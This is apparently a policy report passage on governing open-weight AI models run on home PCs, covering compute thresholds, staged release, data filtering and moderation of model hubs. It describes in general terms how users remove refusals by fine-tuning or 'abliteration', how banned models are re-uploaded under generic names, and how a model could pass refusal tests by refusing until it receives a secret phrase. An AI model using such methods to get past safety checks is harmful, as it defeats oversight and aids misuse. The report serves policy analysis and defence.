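A thousand hijacked gaming PCs would have about as much computing power as a small data center. By the US export measure, 1,000 RTX 5090s are equivalent to about 420 H100s, or a fiftieth of a 20,000-chip cluster. But a criminal who hijacks PCs doesn't have to deal with a cloud company, as he would to rent 420 H100s. The argument for exempting home machines because they do little work is therefore much weaker for a person who controls many of them than for a person who owns one.

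### Does the best performance need a data center?

Home users may get worse results than a data center would from the same model weights. Many models do better when they can reason for longer or try several approaches, which takes more compute per use. This is called inference scaling, and Ord, a researcher at Oxford, examines what would follow if most future progress came from it.

As a rule of thumb, Ord treats a tenfold increase in inference compute as worth 0.7 of a tenfold increase in training compute. If a home user can afford only a hundredth of the inference compute that a data center uses on a task, the disadvantage is:

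0.7 × 2 = 1.4 powers of ten, or a factor of about 25 in training compute.

Training compute for language models grew about fivefold a year from 2020 to 2024, so a factor of 25 equals about two years of growth at that pace. Open-weight models would then be less useful to their owners and less dangerous, because each user would still have to supply the computing power for reasoning, even though the developer had already done the training.

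Later in the year, Ord (2025) wrote more cautiously in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* that inference scaling would "somewhat" reduce the benefits and risks of open-weight models. Gains often level off once inference compute has grown by a few powers of ten. Ord also made an important exception for people who need high performance on only a few tasks, such as getting information about chemical or biological weapons. They can use a lot of compute on those tasks, so inference scaling increases the number of models that are good enough for them. At home, they can get more compute by running the machine for longer. A question that normally takes ten minutes would get 100 times as much compute if the machine ran for about 17 hours.

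The protection also weakens if developers can build the results of long reasoning into a model's weights. Ord's example is AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that plays the board game Go. It searched through possible moves to improve on its first guesses, trained on the results to make those guesses better, and repeated the cycle. After 40 days, its rating without search was 3,055, roughly the strength of a human professional, but search still raised it to 5,185. Ord thinks the same method might work for language models but is unsure how far it would go.

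Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) argues, in reply to Ord, that high inference costs don't last. It estimates very roughly that the cost of reaching a given capability falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year, partly because developers train small models on the reasoning of larger ones. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score 27 percent on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score. A machine generating 35 tokens per second would take about two weeks to produce the first amount and less than two days to produce the second.

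If the inference compute needed for a given ability keeps falling at Epoch AI's rate, a hundredfold disadvantage in compute would delay that ability on home machines by only two to three years. Epoch AI cautions that the decline may slow, because models below a certain size probably can't be good general agents. Small models trained in this way also tend to be brittle.

The reason a run is long also matters. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* argues that a bigger task naturally takes more compute, just as it takes a person more hours. Redwood counts a gain as inference scaling only if it comes from spending more relative to what a human would cost for the same task. When a run is long only because the task is big, a home user with the same model gets equally good work but waits longer for it.

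### Is anyone using the head start?

Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, uses "adaptation buffer" to mean the time before an AI ability spreads, when governments know roughly what criminals and terrorists will soon be able to do. Toner supports short delays in releasing weights and better forecasts of dangerous abilities because both lengthen the buffer. But permanently keeping an ability from spreading would require controls that grew more intrusive and less effective over time. Toner would put most of the effort into preparation, such as helping power companies improve their security, screening DNA orders, and stockpiling protective equipment.

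Toner admits that the buffer may be too short, for example if someone finds a technique that suddenly makes existing models much better at hacking. There are already signs of this. Aspen Digital reports that Niels Provos replicated some of Mythos's findings with older Claude models by improving the software that directs their work. Toner also limits the argument to misuse by people and is less confident that adaptation would work against AI systems that escape human control.

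Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, sort the possible preparations by when they take effect. If criminals might use AI to attack a hospital, governments can:

- help to avoid the attack, for example through agreements to catch and prosecute hackers abroad;
- defend against it, by finding and patching flaws in the hospital's software;
- remedy the damage, with backup power and rehearsed plans for restoring the systems.

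These measures work equally well whether a model ran on a gaming PC or in a data center, because none of them depends on knowing which computer ran it. Bernardi and colleagues want governments to keep assessing new risks, choosing responses and measuring whether those responses work. They warn that society took decades to act on the dangers of smoking and has much less time to act on those of AI.

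A falling number of unpatched flaws would be good evidence that defenders are using the head start. Users would also have to install patches before open-weight models could exploit the flaws, which currently means within about four months. Hospitals and utilities could test themselves against the latest open-weight models and publish how often the attacks succeed. In biology, governments could report what share of DNA orders suppliers screen.

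The best public figures are for flaws that Anthropic's models have found in open-source software. The totals for May come from Openwall (2026), a security mailing list, and those for November come from Anthropic's (2026) disclosure dashboard.

| | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Projects with reported flaws | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Flaws known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
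| Share patched | 6 percent | 12 percent |
| Flaws not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The backlog of unpatched flaws tripled, even though the share of flaws that were patched doubled. Maintainers released just over three patches a day, and at that rate they would need almost four years to clear the backlog even if nobody reported another flaw. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in the middle of the period in which the backlog tripled.

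The true backlog of dangerous flaws may be smaller, because maintainers sometimes decide that a flaw isn't worth fixing and Anthropic may not hear about every patch. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the company removed duplicate reports before the November update, so the two columns aren't strictly comparable. But Anthropic's models have also flagged many more possible flaws that nobody has checked yet. Of almost 38,000 candidates, outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 and confirmed 94 percent of those as real.

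In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) is suspicious of the low number of patches and criticizes Anthropic for withholding details. Schneier also rejects the claim that Mythos finds flaws better than other models. If that is right, defenders had less of a head start than Anthropic's announcement suggested.

Anthropic's own explanation is a shortage of people. Its *Project Glasswing* (2026) says that progress used to depend on how quickly people could find flaws, but now depends on how quickly they can verify, disclose and patch them. According to Aspen Digital, several maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they couldn't keep up. A better model in a data center doesn't solve this unless it also helps with the repairs and maintainers trust the results.

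Some analysts doubt that defenders can catch up in time. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) predicts that this will take years, and an article in War on the Rocks argues that defensive AI can't close the gap soon enough. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* recommends that Congress fund the groups that most need help, including open-source developers, small businesses and local utilities, and that it require, or at least strongly encourage, thorough security checks across government and civilian networks.

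## Can rules on training and release make up for exempt hardware?

Rules on training and release can keep some dangerous models off personal machines, but the rules now in force miss many of the models that people run at home. The approach is attractive because nearly all of these models began in a data center, so governments would need to oversee only the companies that train and publish them, not people's PCs. But a model can fit on a desktop, have worrying hacking skills and still fall below the EU's training-compute threshold. Once its developer has published the weights, no government can recover every copy.

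### How much compute goes into a desktop-sized model?

A 128 GB desktop can hold GLM-5.3-Flash, which uses 18 billion active parameters for each token. According to Doubleword, a company that hosts the model, Z.ai trained it on 30 trillion tokens. At 6 FLOP per active parameter per token, that comes to:

6 × (1.8 × 10¹⁰) × (3 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

This is about a third of the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP and a thirtieth of California's. The estimate leaves out post-training, the further training that follows the main stage, but post-training would have to use twice as much compute as the main stage for Flash to reach the EU's threshold. The estimate doesn't omit an earlier training run, because Z.ai trained a new base model for Flash instead of compressing GLM-5.2, according to CometAPI's *Technical Specifications of GLM-5.3-Flash*.

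The training run would cost about $17 million at the prices Sastry and colleagues assumed. It would occupy 1,260 H100s for 100 days, or one RTX 5090 for 1,300 years. Z.ai needed a data center to train the model, though users don't need one to run it.

Other models give similar results. Alibaba trained Qwen3-32B, a 2025 model that fits on a gaming card, on about 36 trillion tokens. Z.ai used 27 trillion tokens in the first part of training an earlier model in the GLM-5 series, according to its paper *GLM-5* (2026). The last row of the table is a hypothetical example the size of Alibaba's 35-billion-parameter sparse models, which use about 3 billion parameters for each token.

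| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Share of the EU threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 18 billion | 30 trillion | 3.2 × 10²⁴ | 32 percent |
| Qwen3-32B | 32 billion | 36 trillion | 6.9 × 10²⁴ | 69 percent |
| GLM-5, first stage | 40 billion | 27 trillion | 6.5 × 10²⁴ | 65 percent |
| Sparse 35-billion-parameter model | 3 billion | 36 trillion (assumed) | 6.5 × 10²³ | 6 percent |

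Like GLM-5, GLM-5.3 has 40 billion active parameters, and it nearly matched Claude Mythos Preview at building exploits. If its base model had similar training, that base model may also have been below the threshold, though later stages of training could have taken GLM-5.3 above it.

### Why do such capable models fall below the line?

Flash took less compute to train partly because it is sparse, meaning it uses only some of its 320 billion parameters for each token. A sparse model can store a great deal of knowledge with much less compute than a model that uses every parameter. If Flash used all of its parameters for every token, the same training would take 5.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, almost six times the EU's threshold.

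Distillation also saves compute, because the small model learns from answers that a larger model has already produced. The EU counts the compute used to generate this training data, but that adds little. If a model with 40 billion active parameters generates a trillion tokens, at 2 FLOP per active parameter per token, it uses 8 × 10²² FLOP, less than 1 percent of the threshold. Training the larger model took far more compute, and unless that counts too, the small model's total will greatly understate the compute used to create it.

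Post-training can then sharply improve a particular skill, as it did when it made GLM-5.3 much better than GLM-5.2 at building exploits. Z.ai rewarded the model for completing tasks in a larger and more varied set of simulated workspaces. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai needed more workspaces than its staff could build, so it had AI agents build some. A regulator who looked only at the main training run could not have told the two models apart.

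Better algorithms have a similar effect over time. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) cites estimates that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given level of ability by a factor of 1.8 to 5.3 each year. At those rates, after 8 to 23 months, an ability that takes 10²⁵ FLOP today would take only as much compute as Flash's main training run.

### What would a lower threshold cover?

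A threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP, where MIRI's draft treaty would ban training, would cover Flash, Qwen3-32B and Open Athena's Marin research model. But it would miss the sparse model in the table, which fits on a gaming graphics card and would need 56 trillion training tokens to reach the threshold.

Lowering the threshold to 10²³ FLOP would cover all of these, along with hundreds of others. In May 2025, Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models above that level, of which it considered only 156 notable. A month later, *Over 30 AI models have been trained at the scale of GPT-4*, another Epoch AI study, counted just over 30 above 10²⁵ FLOP. Lowering the threshold a hundredfold would therefore have covered about ten times as many models, and developers have released many more since. The counts also leave out most modified versions. For example, Epoch AI treats DeepSeek's V3 and R1 as one model because DeepSeek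 made R1 by further training V3.

Regulators already face pressure to raise the compute threshold. Epoch AI projected about 30 notable models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 (roughly 60 to 500) by 2030. It concluded that regulators would need either more capacity or a threshold that changes with the technology. Raising the threshold would keep their workload manageable, but it would exempt even more of the models that fit on home machines.

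The EU's AI Act partly makes up for exempt hardware by letting the Commission designate a model as posing systemic risk even if its training compute is below 10²⁵ FLOP, based on evidence such as its abilities and number of users. This suits a model like Flash better than a lower threshold would, since the Commission could designate one dangerous model without burdening hundreds of harmless ones. Without a designation, a developer that publishes a smaller model under an open-source licence must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data, but it doesn't have to assess whether the model could help criminals.

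### Testing before release

A test can prevent harm only if it comes before the weights are public and someone is prepared to act on a bad result. CAISI (2026) finished assessing GLM-5.2 on July 8, 22 days after Z.ai released it. CAISI found that the model's safeguards allowed it to help build exploits, but by then anyone could have downloaded the weights.

Testers also need to measure what the model can do after someone has modified it, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss-120b. A test of the ordinary version would measure refusals that a home user can remove.

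Even a good test is valid for only a limited time, because better software for directing a model can raise its abilities long after release, as happened with older Claude models.

### How much did Z.ai's two-week delay achieve?

On August 14, Z.ai announced that it would hold back GLM-5.3's weights for about two weeks while it tested the model and strengthened its safeguards. Axios reports that only selected security partners would have access in the meantime. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, told Baptista and Chen that, as far as he knew, no Chinese lab had previously cited safety publicly as the reason for delaying an open release.

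The two-week delay gave the partners a chance to find and report flaws before attackers had the model. But repairs take far longer than that. At the recent pace, two weeks is enough time for maintainers to fix only about 45 of the thousands of flaws that Anthropic has reported to them.

The delay also didn't cover Flash, which many more people can run. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai published Flash's weights under the permissive MIT licence while it was still holding back those of the larger model.

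Z.ai also said that only verified users would get the model's most sensitive hacking functions. A company can enforce that on its own service, but the owner of a downloaded copy can remove the restriction unless the developer left the ability out of the published weights. Anthropic's tests of GLM-5.3 suggest that Z.ai did not leave it out.

Staged release would work better if the stages depended on results instead of dates. For example, a developer could delay the next stage until vendors had patched the flaws that the model found in widely used software, or until outside testers had tried to remove its safeguards. Neither would make the weights safe forever, but the delay would give defenders patched software or test results.

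### Keeping the weights private

When a developer keeps its weights private, governments can act through it quickly. On June 12, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5. According to Khawam's *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026), Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all customers worldwide. FDD's *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026) reports that the department had lifted the controls by early July.

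Anthropic's American customers lost access too, which shows how imprecise this power can be. But no official could have switched off a model that people had already downloaded.

One company's restraint protects people only until another company publishes a similar model, which took about four months in the case of Mythos Preview. Competitors can also train their own models on a closed model's answers, so keeping the weights private doesn't fully keep the ability private. Withholding weights delays the spread of an ability, usually for longer than a staged release does.

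### Can developers leave dangerous knowledge out?

A developer can try to keep a model from learning the answers to dangerous questions, instead of training it to refuse them. The best evidence for this approach comes from *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and, for some of them, removed text related to biological threats from the training data. The filtered models did much worse than the others on questions about the subject, but just as well on unrelated tasks.

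The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models for up to 10,000 steps on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, but the models still showed substantial resistance. Safeguards that developers add after the main training had rarely withstood more than a few dozen steps of fine-tuning.

In computing terms, however, this was a small attack:

6 × (6.9 × 10⁹) × (3 × 10⁸) ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.

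An RTX 5090 could do that much computing in under two days, though fully fine-tuning such a model needs more memory than the card has. Collecting 300 million tokens of relevant text would probably be harder for an amateur than finding the computing power. A well-funded group could do both, and could train for much longer than the researchers did.

The filtered models could still use dangerous information that the researchers supplied in the prompt. Someone at home could do the same by giving the model scientific papers or letting it search the web. Filtering therefore helps most when the missing knowledge is hard to find or when the user wouldn't recognize the right documents.

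Filters also miss some harmful material. Anthropic's *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025) reports that filtering cut a model's score on questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from 33.7 to 30.8 percent. Random guessing would score 25 percent, so filtering removed about a third of the model's advantage over chance.

Specialized biology models are a harder case. The Arc Institute left viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms out of Evo 2's training data. But *Open-weight genome language model safeguards* (Black et al., 2025) reports that fine-tuning the model on the genomes of viruses that infect humans restored some of the missing ability. Those genomes are in public databases, so an attacker wouldn't need to gather rare material.

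Filtering training data is unlikely to do much about hacking. Building an exploit draws on ordinary programming knowledge, which a useful coding model has to learn, and GLM-5.3 gained much of its skill through practice rather than from existing text. Filtering also can't stop offenders from customizing image generators with their own abusive pictures, though it could make the original models less useful to them.

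### Weights that resist modification

Some researchers have tried to train models to keep refusing harmful requests after fine-tuning. One method simulates attacks during training by repeatedly fine-tuning a copy of the model for harmful tasks, then adjusting the original so that the same attack would work less well. If this succeeded, a developer could publish a model whose safeguards would survive fine-tuning by users.

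Safeguards for open-weight models have so far been disappointing. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) retested leading methods and found that small changes to the attack could defeat them. They warned that even careful tests can overstate a safeguard's durability, because its designers may not try the variations that work. A home user can keep trying variations in private, with no provider to notice the failed attempts.

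Leading open-weight models don't appear to have working safeguards against modification. GLM-5.3's refusals, for example, are easy to remove. A law that required modification-resistant weights today would in practice either ban open release or allow safeguards that don't work.

### Who answers for a modified model?

The EU's rules on modified models are unlikely to apply to anyone who removes a model's refusals, because the Commission's usual test is whether the change used more than a third of the original training compute.

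A third of GLM-5.3-Flash's training compute would be about 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which would take an RTX 5090 more than 400 years. Fine-tuning Flash on 300 million tokens, as much text as the attackers in *Deep Ignorance* used, would take about 1/33,000 of that compute. Some methods of removing refusals involve almost no training.

If the modifier doesn't know and can't estimate how much compute the original took, the guidelines use a fixed figure instead. For a model below the systemic-risk threshold, this is a third of 10²³ FLOP, which would still take an RTX 5090 about 13 years. Even a modifier who exceeds the limit takes on duties only for the modification.

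The test makes sense for companies that adapt a model to answer customers' questions, because it spares thousands of small firms paperwork meant for AI developers. But it measures how much work goes into a change rather than how the change affects the model's behavior. An afternoon's work can remove all of a model's refusals, while a change that takes far more work might only teach it another language.

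A rule could instead place duties on anyone who publishes a version of a model with its safeguards removed, however little compute that took. It would apply to companies that sell access to such models. Anonymous uploaders would be harder to find. The rule would not cover someone who modifies a model at home and never shares it, though criminal law still applies to what that person does with the model.

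### The United States leaves open weights out of its reviews

Most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese (Hedlin, 2026, *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*), so US rules for developers do little to control which models Americans can download. The EU's AI Act applies to any developer that offers a model in the EU, but collecting a fine from a company with no European business could be difficult.

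The US government has also chosen to leave American open-weight models out of its pre-release reviews for now. In June, President Trump signed an order that lets the government access certain models up to 30 days before release, according to Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026). That would have been long enough for an assessment like CAISI's of GLM-5.2. But the review framework that the White House showed to AI companies in August covers only closed American models with the most advanced hacking abilities. Open-weight models may be reviewed later if their abilities advance significantly. Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, adds that the reviews are voluntary and that the White House had no plans to publish the framework.

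Chinese models have caused more argument in Washington. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said sanctions are "on the table", according to an essay in Lawfare. NVIDIA, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organizations signed a letter against broad restrictions on open models. The lobbying continued in December, when the Business Software Alliance urged lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models because they lower costs across the economy (Dille (2026), in *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

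An essay in Tech Policy Press agrees with the companies that a ban would be a terrible idea but argues that open models shouldn't be exempt from duties to reduce risk. Hedlin wants the government to make safer American open-weight models a national priority, partly so that the world doesn't depend on Chinese ones. Safer models could help businesses and ordinary users, but they wouldn't help against criminals, who can pick whichever model refuses least.

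### China could restrict open releases but mostly hasn't

China has more influence than any other country over which capable models people can run at home. In a July speech, President Xi Jinping called for encouraging open source but also for keeping AI secure and controllable. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, concluded in August that the government had not yet decided how to balance these goals.

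On October 16, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The commerce ministry's notice, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), invited comments until November 15. It also required companies, starting immediately, to register before exporting any of the listed technologies until the final rules take effect. Within a week, a state-linked media account said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them abroad, according to *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026).

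China's commerce ministry told Xinhua, the state news agency, that the draft revision of its export control catalogue would ban exports of technology for generating malicious code with AI and restrict exports of technology for finding software flaws with AI (谢 and 黄, 2026, *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*). But companies that open-source AI technology would get a licence automatically, almost as soon as they applied. The controls would not cover technology that is already public, so they couldn't affect GLM-5.3 or any other model that people have already downloaded.

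Registration for an automatic licence gives officials a list of planned releases and a procedure they could tighten, though it doesn't involve a safety test. Catherine Thorbecke similarly argues in The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) that Beijing is making clear that it can cut off the supply of open models but isn't doing so. If Beijing did cut off the supply, people elsewhere would keep the models they already had but might wait longer for better ones.

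The Chinese draft also exempts personal devices. Installing a restricted model on servers abroad would count as an export of technology, although companies could get an automatic licence in lower-risk cases, such as when they own the servers. Offering a lightweight version that runs on a user's device would not count as an export.

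## Can model hubs, app stores and operating systems act as gatekeepers?

Model hubs, app stores and operating systems can keep dangerous tools away from many casual users, but a determined person can get around all of them, and they would hardly slow an organized group. Regulators are still interested in them because rules on training miss many of the models that people run at home, and each of those models has to reach the user's device somehow. Regulators would also have few companies to deal with, since Hugging Face is the dominant hub, and Apple, Google and Microsoft make the operating systems on nearly all phones and PCs.

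### How does a model reach a home PC?

The developer uploads the weights to a hub. Someone else, often a volunteer or a company such as Unsloth, converts them to a smaller format. The usual format for home use is GGUF, a single file that holds the compressed weights and the settings needed to run them. The user opens this file with a local runner, a program that loads the weights and does the calculations. llama.cpp is a free runner whose code is public, and Ollama is a popular program that makes local models easier to use. On a phone, the runner is usually part of an app. The operating system controls whether the program can start.

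| Step | Who controls it | How a user can go around it |
|---|---|---|
| Hub | The hub's owner, such as Hugging Face | Use another hub or a file-sharing network |
| Conversion | Whoever publishes the smaller file | Convert the original weights at home with free software |
| Local runner | The program's developers | Use an older version or a modified copy |
| App | Apple or Google on phones; often nobody on PCs | Use a website, an app from outside the store, or a PC |
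| Operating system | Apple, Google or Microsoft | Override the warning, or install Linux |

Converting a model and running it locally are the hardest steps to control. If the developers of llama.cpp made it reject certain models, anyone could copy the public code, delete the check and publish the modified version. Ollama has its own library of models, but users can also load a model file from their own disk.

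A hub has more control, especially over large models. A 2 GB image generator fits on a USB stick, but the full weights of GLM-5.2 take up 1.51 TB, and few websites will let anyone download a file that size for free. Hubs have competitors, though, including Alibaba's ModelScope in China, which a US regulator would struggle to control. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2023) lists 11 hubs, including a peer-to-peer one with no known home country and no content policy. People can also share weights without a hub, as they did in March 2023 with Meta's first LLaMA model, which the company had offered only to approved researchers.

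### Why is a model harder to moderate than a photo?

A hub can't easily judge a model by looking at its billions of numbers, as a moderator can judge a photo, and Gorwa and Veale give two reasons why.

A model can contain content that nobody can see in its file. GPT-J, an early open language model, memorized at least 1 percent of its training data and could repeat it. Models can also combine what they have learned into something new, such as a real person's voice speaking words that the person never said. A model hub often has no access to the training data, so it may discover a problem only after many people have used the model.

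Gorwa and Veale argue that hosting a model that readily reproduces an illegal picture is much like hosting a compressed copy of the picture. UK law already covers data that someone can convert into an indecent image of a child. But it is unclear when a general image generator becomes equivalent to the pictures it could make. The ability to make them might be enough, or the uploader might also have to include a prompt that produces them.

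The other reason is that a model is a tool with many uses. A hub could judge it in three ways:

- **Intended use:** what the developer says the model is for, or what its name and description suggest.
- **Realized use:** what people have actually done with it.
- **Potential use:** what it could do in the wrong hands.

A hub can judge a model by its intended, realized or potential use. Gorwa and Veale compare these standards to legal tests based on intent, knowledge and strict liability. Intended use is the easiest to check, because a moderator only has to read the model's page. To check realized use, the hub has to learn what happened after the download, which is especially hard when the model runs on a home PC. Checking potential use requires expert testing.

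In 2023, Gorwa and Veale found that existing laws largely did not cover model hubs. The EU's Digital Services Act reserves its strictest duties for platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Hugging Face has more than 18 million users worldwide (Huang, 2026, *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*), so it is probably still well below that threshold. The Act's lighter duties also apply to smaller platforms, which must, for example, enforce their own terms proportionately.

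Hugging Face had no detailed content policy when it faced its first big controversy. In 2022, the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher trained a language model on posts from a notoriously hateful section of the forum 4chan, let it post there more than 30,000 times, and uploaded it to the hub. Hugging Face's chief executive first suggested leaving the model up with more warnings and without the one-click tools for running it, but the staff eventually blocked all access.

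The company has since written a policy that covers models. Uploaders can also "gate" a model, which requires users to accept a licence and give the uploader their contact details before downloading it. Gating doesn't stop someone with a throwaway account, and anyone who downloads the file can pass it on.

### Banned by one hub, re-uploaded to another

In May 2025, Civitai, a hub for image generators, banned models that imitate real people. Payment companies had pressured it because they didn't want to be associated with sexual images made without consent. Researchers at the University of Zurich found that Civitai deleted at least 50,000 such models.

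Users had already begun to save copies. By July they had moved more than 5,000 to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. They organized the work in a chat group with hundreds of members, and they shared software that transferred models in batches. On Hugging Face they gave the files generic names such as "Test model", so a search for a celebrity's name found nothing. A separate website matched the original names to the new locations.

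That website could also find a model by its hash, a short code calculated from the file's contents. Hugging Face could have used hashes to block exact copies of anything on Civitai's list of deletions. But changing a single byte gives a file a new hash, so this would have worked only until the uploaders noticed the block and altered their files.

The ban still had some effect. The copies 404 Media found amount to about a tenth of the models Civitai deleted, and people had to know about the other website to find them. Casual users would have had much more trouble getting the models, but members of the chat group lost little.

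Hugging Face relied heavily on other people to find models for making deepfake porn on its site. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* reports that the company removed some of the models after journalists sent it the links, but left others up and didn't ban the main uploaders. Many of the files were LoRAs, small add-ons that adapt an image generator to a particular person or style. Removing files one at a time achieves little if the same accounts can keep uploading.

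Payment companies changed Civitai's policy faster than any law did. They probably have less influence over Hugging Face, because people download most models there for free and the uploaders earn nothing, although the company charges for computing and other services.

### The models with their safeguards removed

In July 2026, Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models with labels such as "abliterated" or "uncensored", which mean someone has removed the model's refusals. That was about 0.2 percent of the 2.9 million models on the site. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) found in November that many were still available.

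Hugging Face's policy prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorized access or generate malicious code. In early October, the company removed a version of GLM-5.3 whose name included the words "abliterated for offensive cyber". But the same creator still offered another version with its refusals removed, which supposedly turned down only 7.5 percent of harmful requests. A different creator's version stayed up even though its page described it as built for offensive cybersecurity and claimed it had produced working ransomware. Hugging Face didn't tell Stokel-Walker why it had removed one and not the others.

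Gorwa and Veale's three tests would give different results here. A test of intended use catches models advertised for attacks, but their creators can avoid it by changing the name, as the Civitai users did. A test of realized use catches almost nothing, because nobody reports how a downloaded model was used. A test of potential use would catch all 6,500, but also the original GLM-5.3, since anyone with the right equipment can remove its refusals.

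Hugging Face could measure refusals itself instead of relying on labels. Suppose it ran every model on the site for ten minutes on one data-center chip, at the $5.60 an hour that Sastry and colleagues assumed:

- Time: 3 million × 10 minutes = 500,000 hours.
- Cost: 500,000 × $5.60 = $2.8 million.

The real cost could be higher, because the largest models need several chips, or lower, because many models don't produce text. Either way, a company worth $13 billion could afford it. Deciding what to do with the results would be harder, because the "base" models that researchers use have had no training in refusing requests and would fail the test too. An uploader could also get a model through the test by training it to refuse until it receives a secret phrase.

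Hugging Face already scans uploads for malicious code. OODA Loop's *Hackers have uploaded thousands of malicious files to Hugging Face repository* describes a fake model, supposedly from the genetic testing company 23andMe, that contained code to steal passwords. People downloaded it thousands of times before anyone noticed. Hugging Face now shows users the scan results before they download a file. The scan protects the person downloading a model, but not the people that person might use it to harm.

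Some of the demand for unrestricted models is legitimate. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote a popular tool for removing refusals, says it merely turns a model into "an answering machine". He says most of the demand comes from research, according to *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026). Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that such models help professionals investigate flaws. But he told Stokel-Walker that criminals removing safeguards themselves differs from a site distributing the results to everyone. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, doubts that the benefits outweigh the risks.

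Woodward's gap is widest for the largest models. Someone can modify a small model on a gaming PC, but the owner of a 512 GB Mac Studio would probably have to rent data-center chips to modify GLM-5.3, even though the Mac can run a compressed copy. If Hugging Face removed the already modified versions, many individuals would be left with a model that still refuses some requests. A criminal group, however, could rent the chips once and share the modified model among its members.

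### The tools that Hugging Face runs itself

Hugging Face has much more power over its "Spaces", small web apps that let people try a model in their browser. Spaces run on Hugging Face's servers, so the company could in principle apply the same safeguards as any other hosted service.

Hugging Face has done little gatekeeping, according to *Unmoderated by Design* (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026), an audit by the European non-profit AI Forensics. The researchers used a language model to read the code of popular Spaces (apps hosted on Hugging Face) that produce images or video. Only 3 percent checked what they produced, and none checked the user's request or photo. The researchers then asked the models behind nine leading image-editing Spaces to undress a woman in an AI-generated picture, and seven did. Gemini and ChatGPT refuse such requests (Stan, 2026, *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses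 people, report finds*).

To measure demand, the researchers set up image-editing Spaces that recorded requests and returned only an error message. They received 1,081 different requests in a week. An AI classifier labelled 73 percent of them sexual, and 83 percent of those were requests to undress or otherwise sexualize the person in the picture. About 7 percent of the sexual requests, or roughly 50, involved a minor. The researchers hadn't advertised the Spaces for sexual use. But people turned away by other services may be especially likely to try such tools, so the figures don't describe Hugging Face's users in general. It is also unclear how many of the pictures showed real people.

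The audit led to political pressure. *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* (Loupia, 2026) reports that France's high commissioner for children referred the findings to the European Commission, the media regulator Arcom, and Pharos, the police service for reporting illegal content. In a letter published by the Joint Economic Committee (2026) of the US Congress, Senator Maggie Hassan asked Hugging Face what it was doing about the problem. She cited a news report that the company had admitted a "gap" in safeguards but said it was technically unable to filter prompts or scan outputs across the whole platform.

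Hugging Face would find it hard to apply a single filter to every Space because each creator writes their own code. But most of the few Spaces that did check their images used a free, ready-made filter, and Hugging Face could require something similar in every public image editor. The EU's new ban on nudification tools may also lead the company to act, though it's unclear whether Hugging Face or the creator of a Space would count as the provider.

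Better moderation of Spaces would mainly stop casual users, who seem to be responsible for much of this abuse. Bouchaud and Semenzin note that people usually make such images on cloud services rather than on their own machines. Someone with a gaming graphics card could download the same model and run it without the filter, but many people who typed a request into a free web page wouldn't know how.

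### What would NVIDIA's purchase change?

In September, NVIDIA agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. NVIDIA expects the sale to close in the first half of 2027. The US Justice Department is asking whether the deal would let NVIDIA "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI" and use it to hurt rivals, according to *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026).

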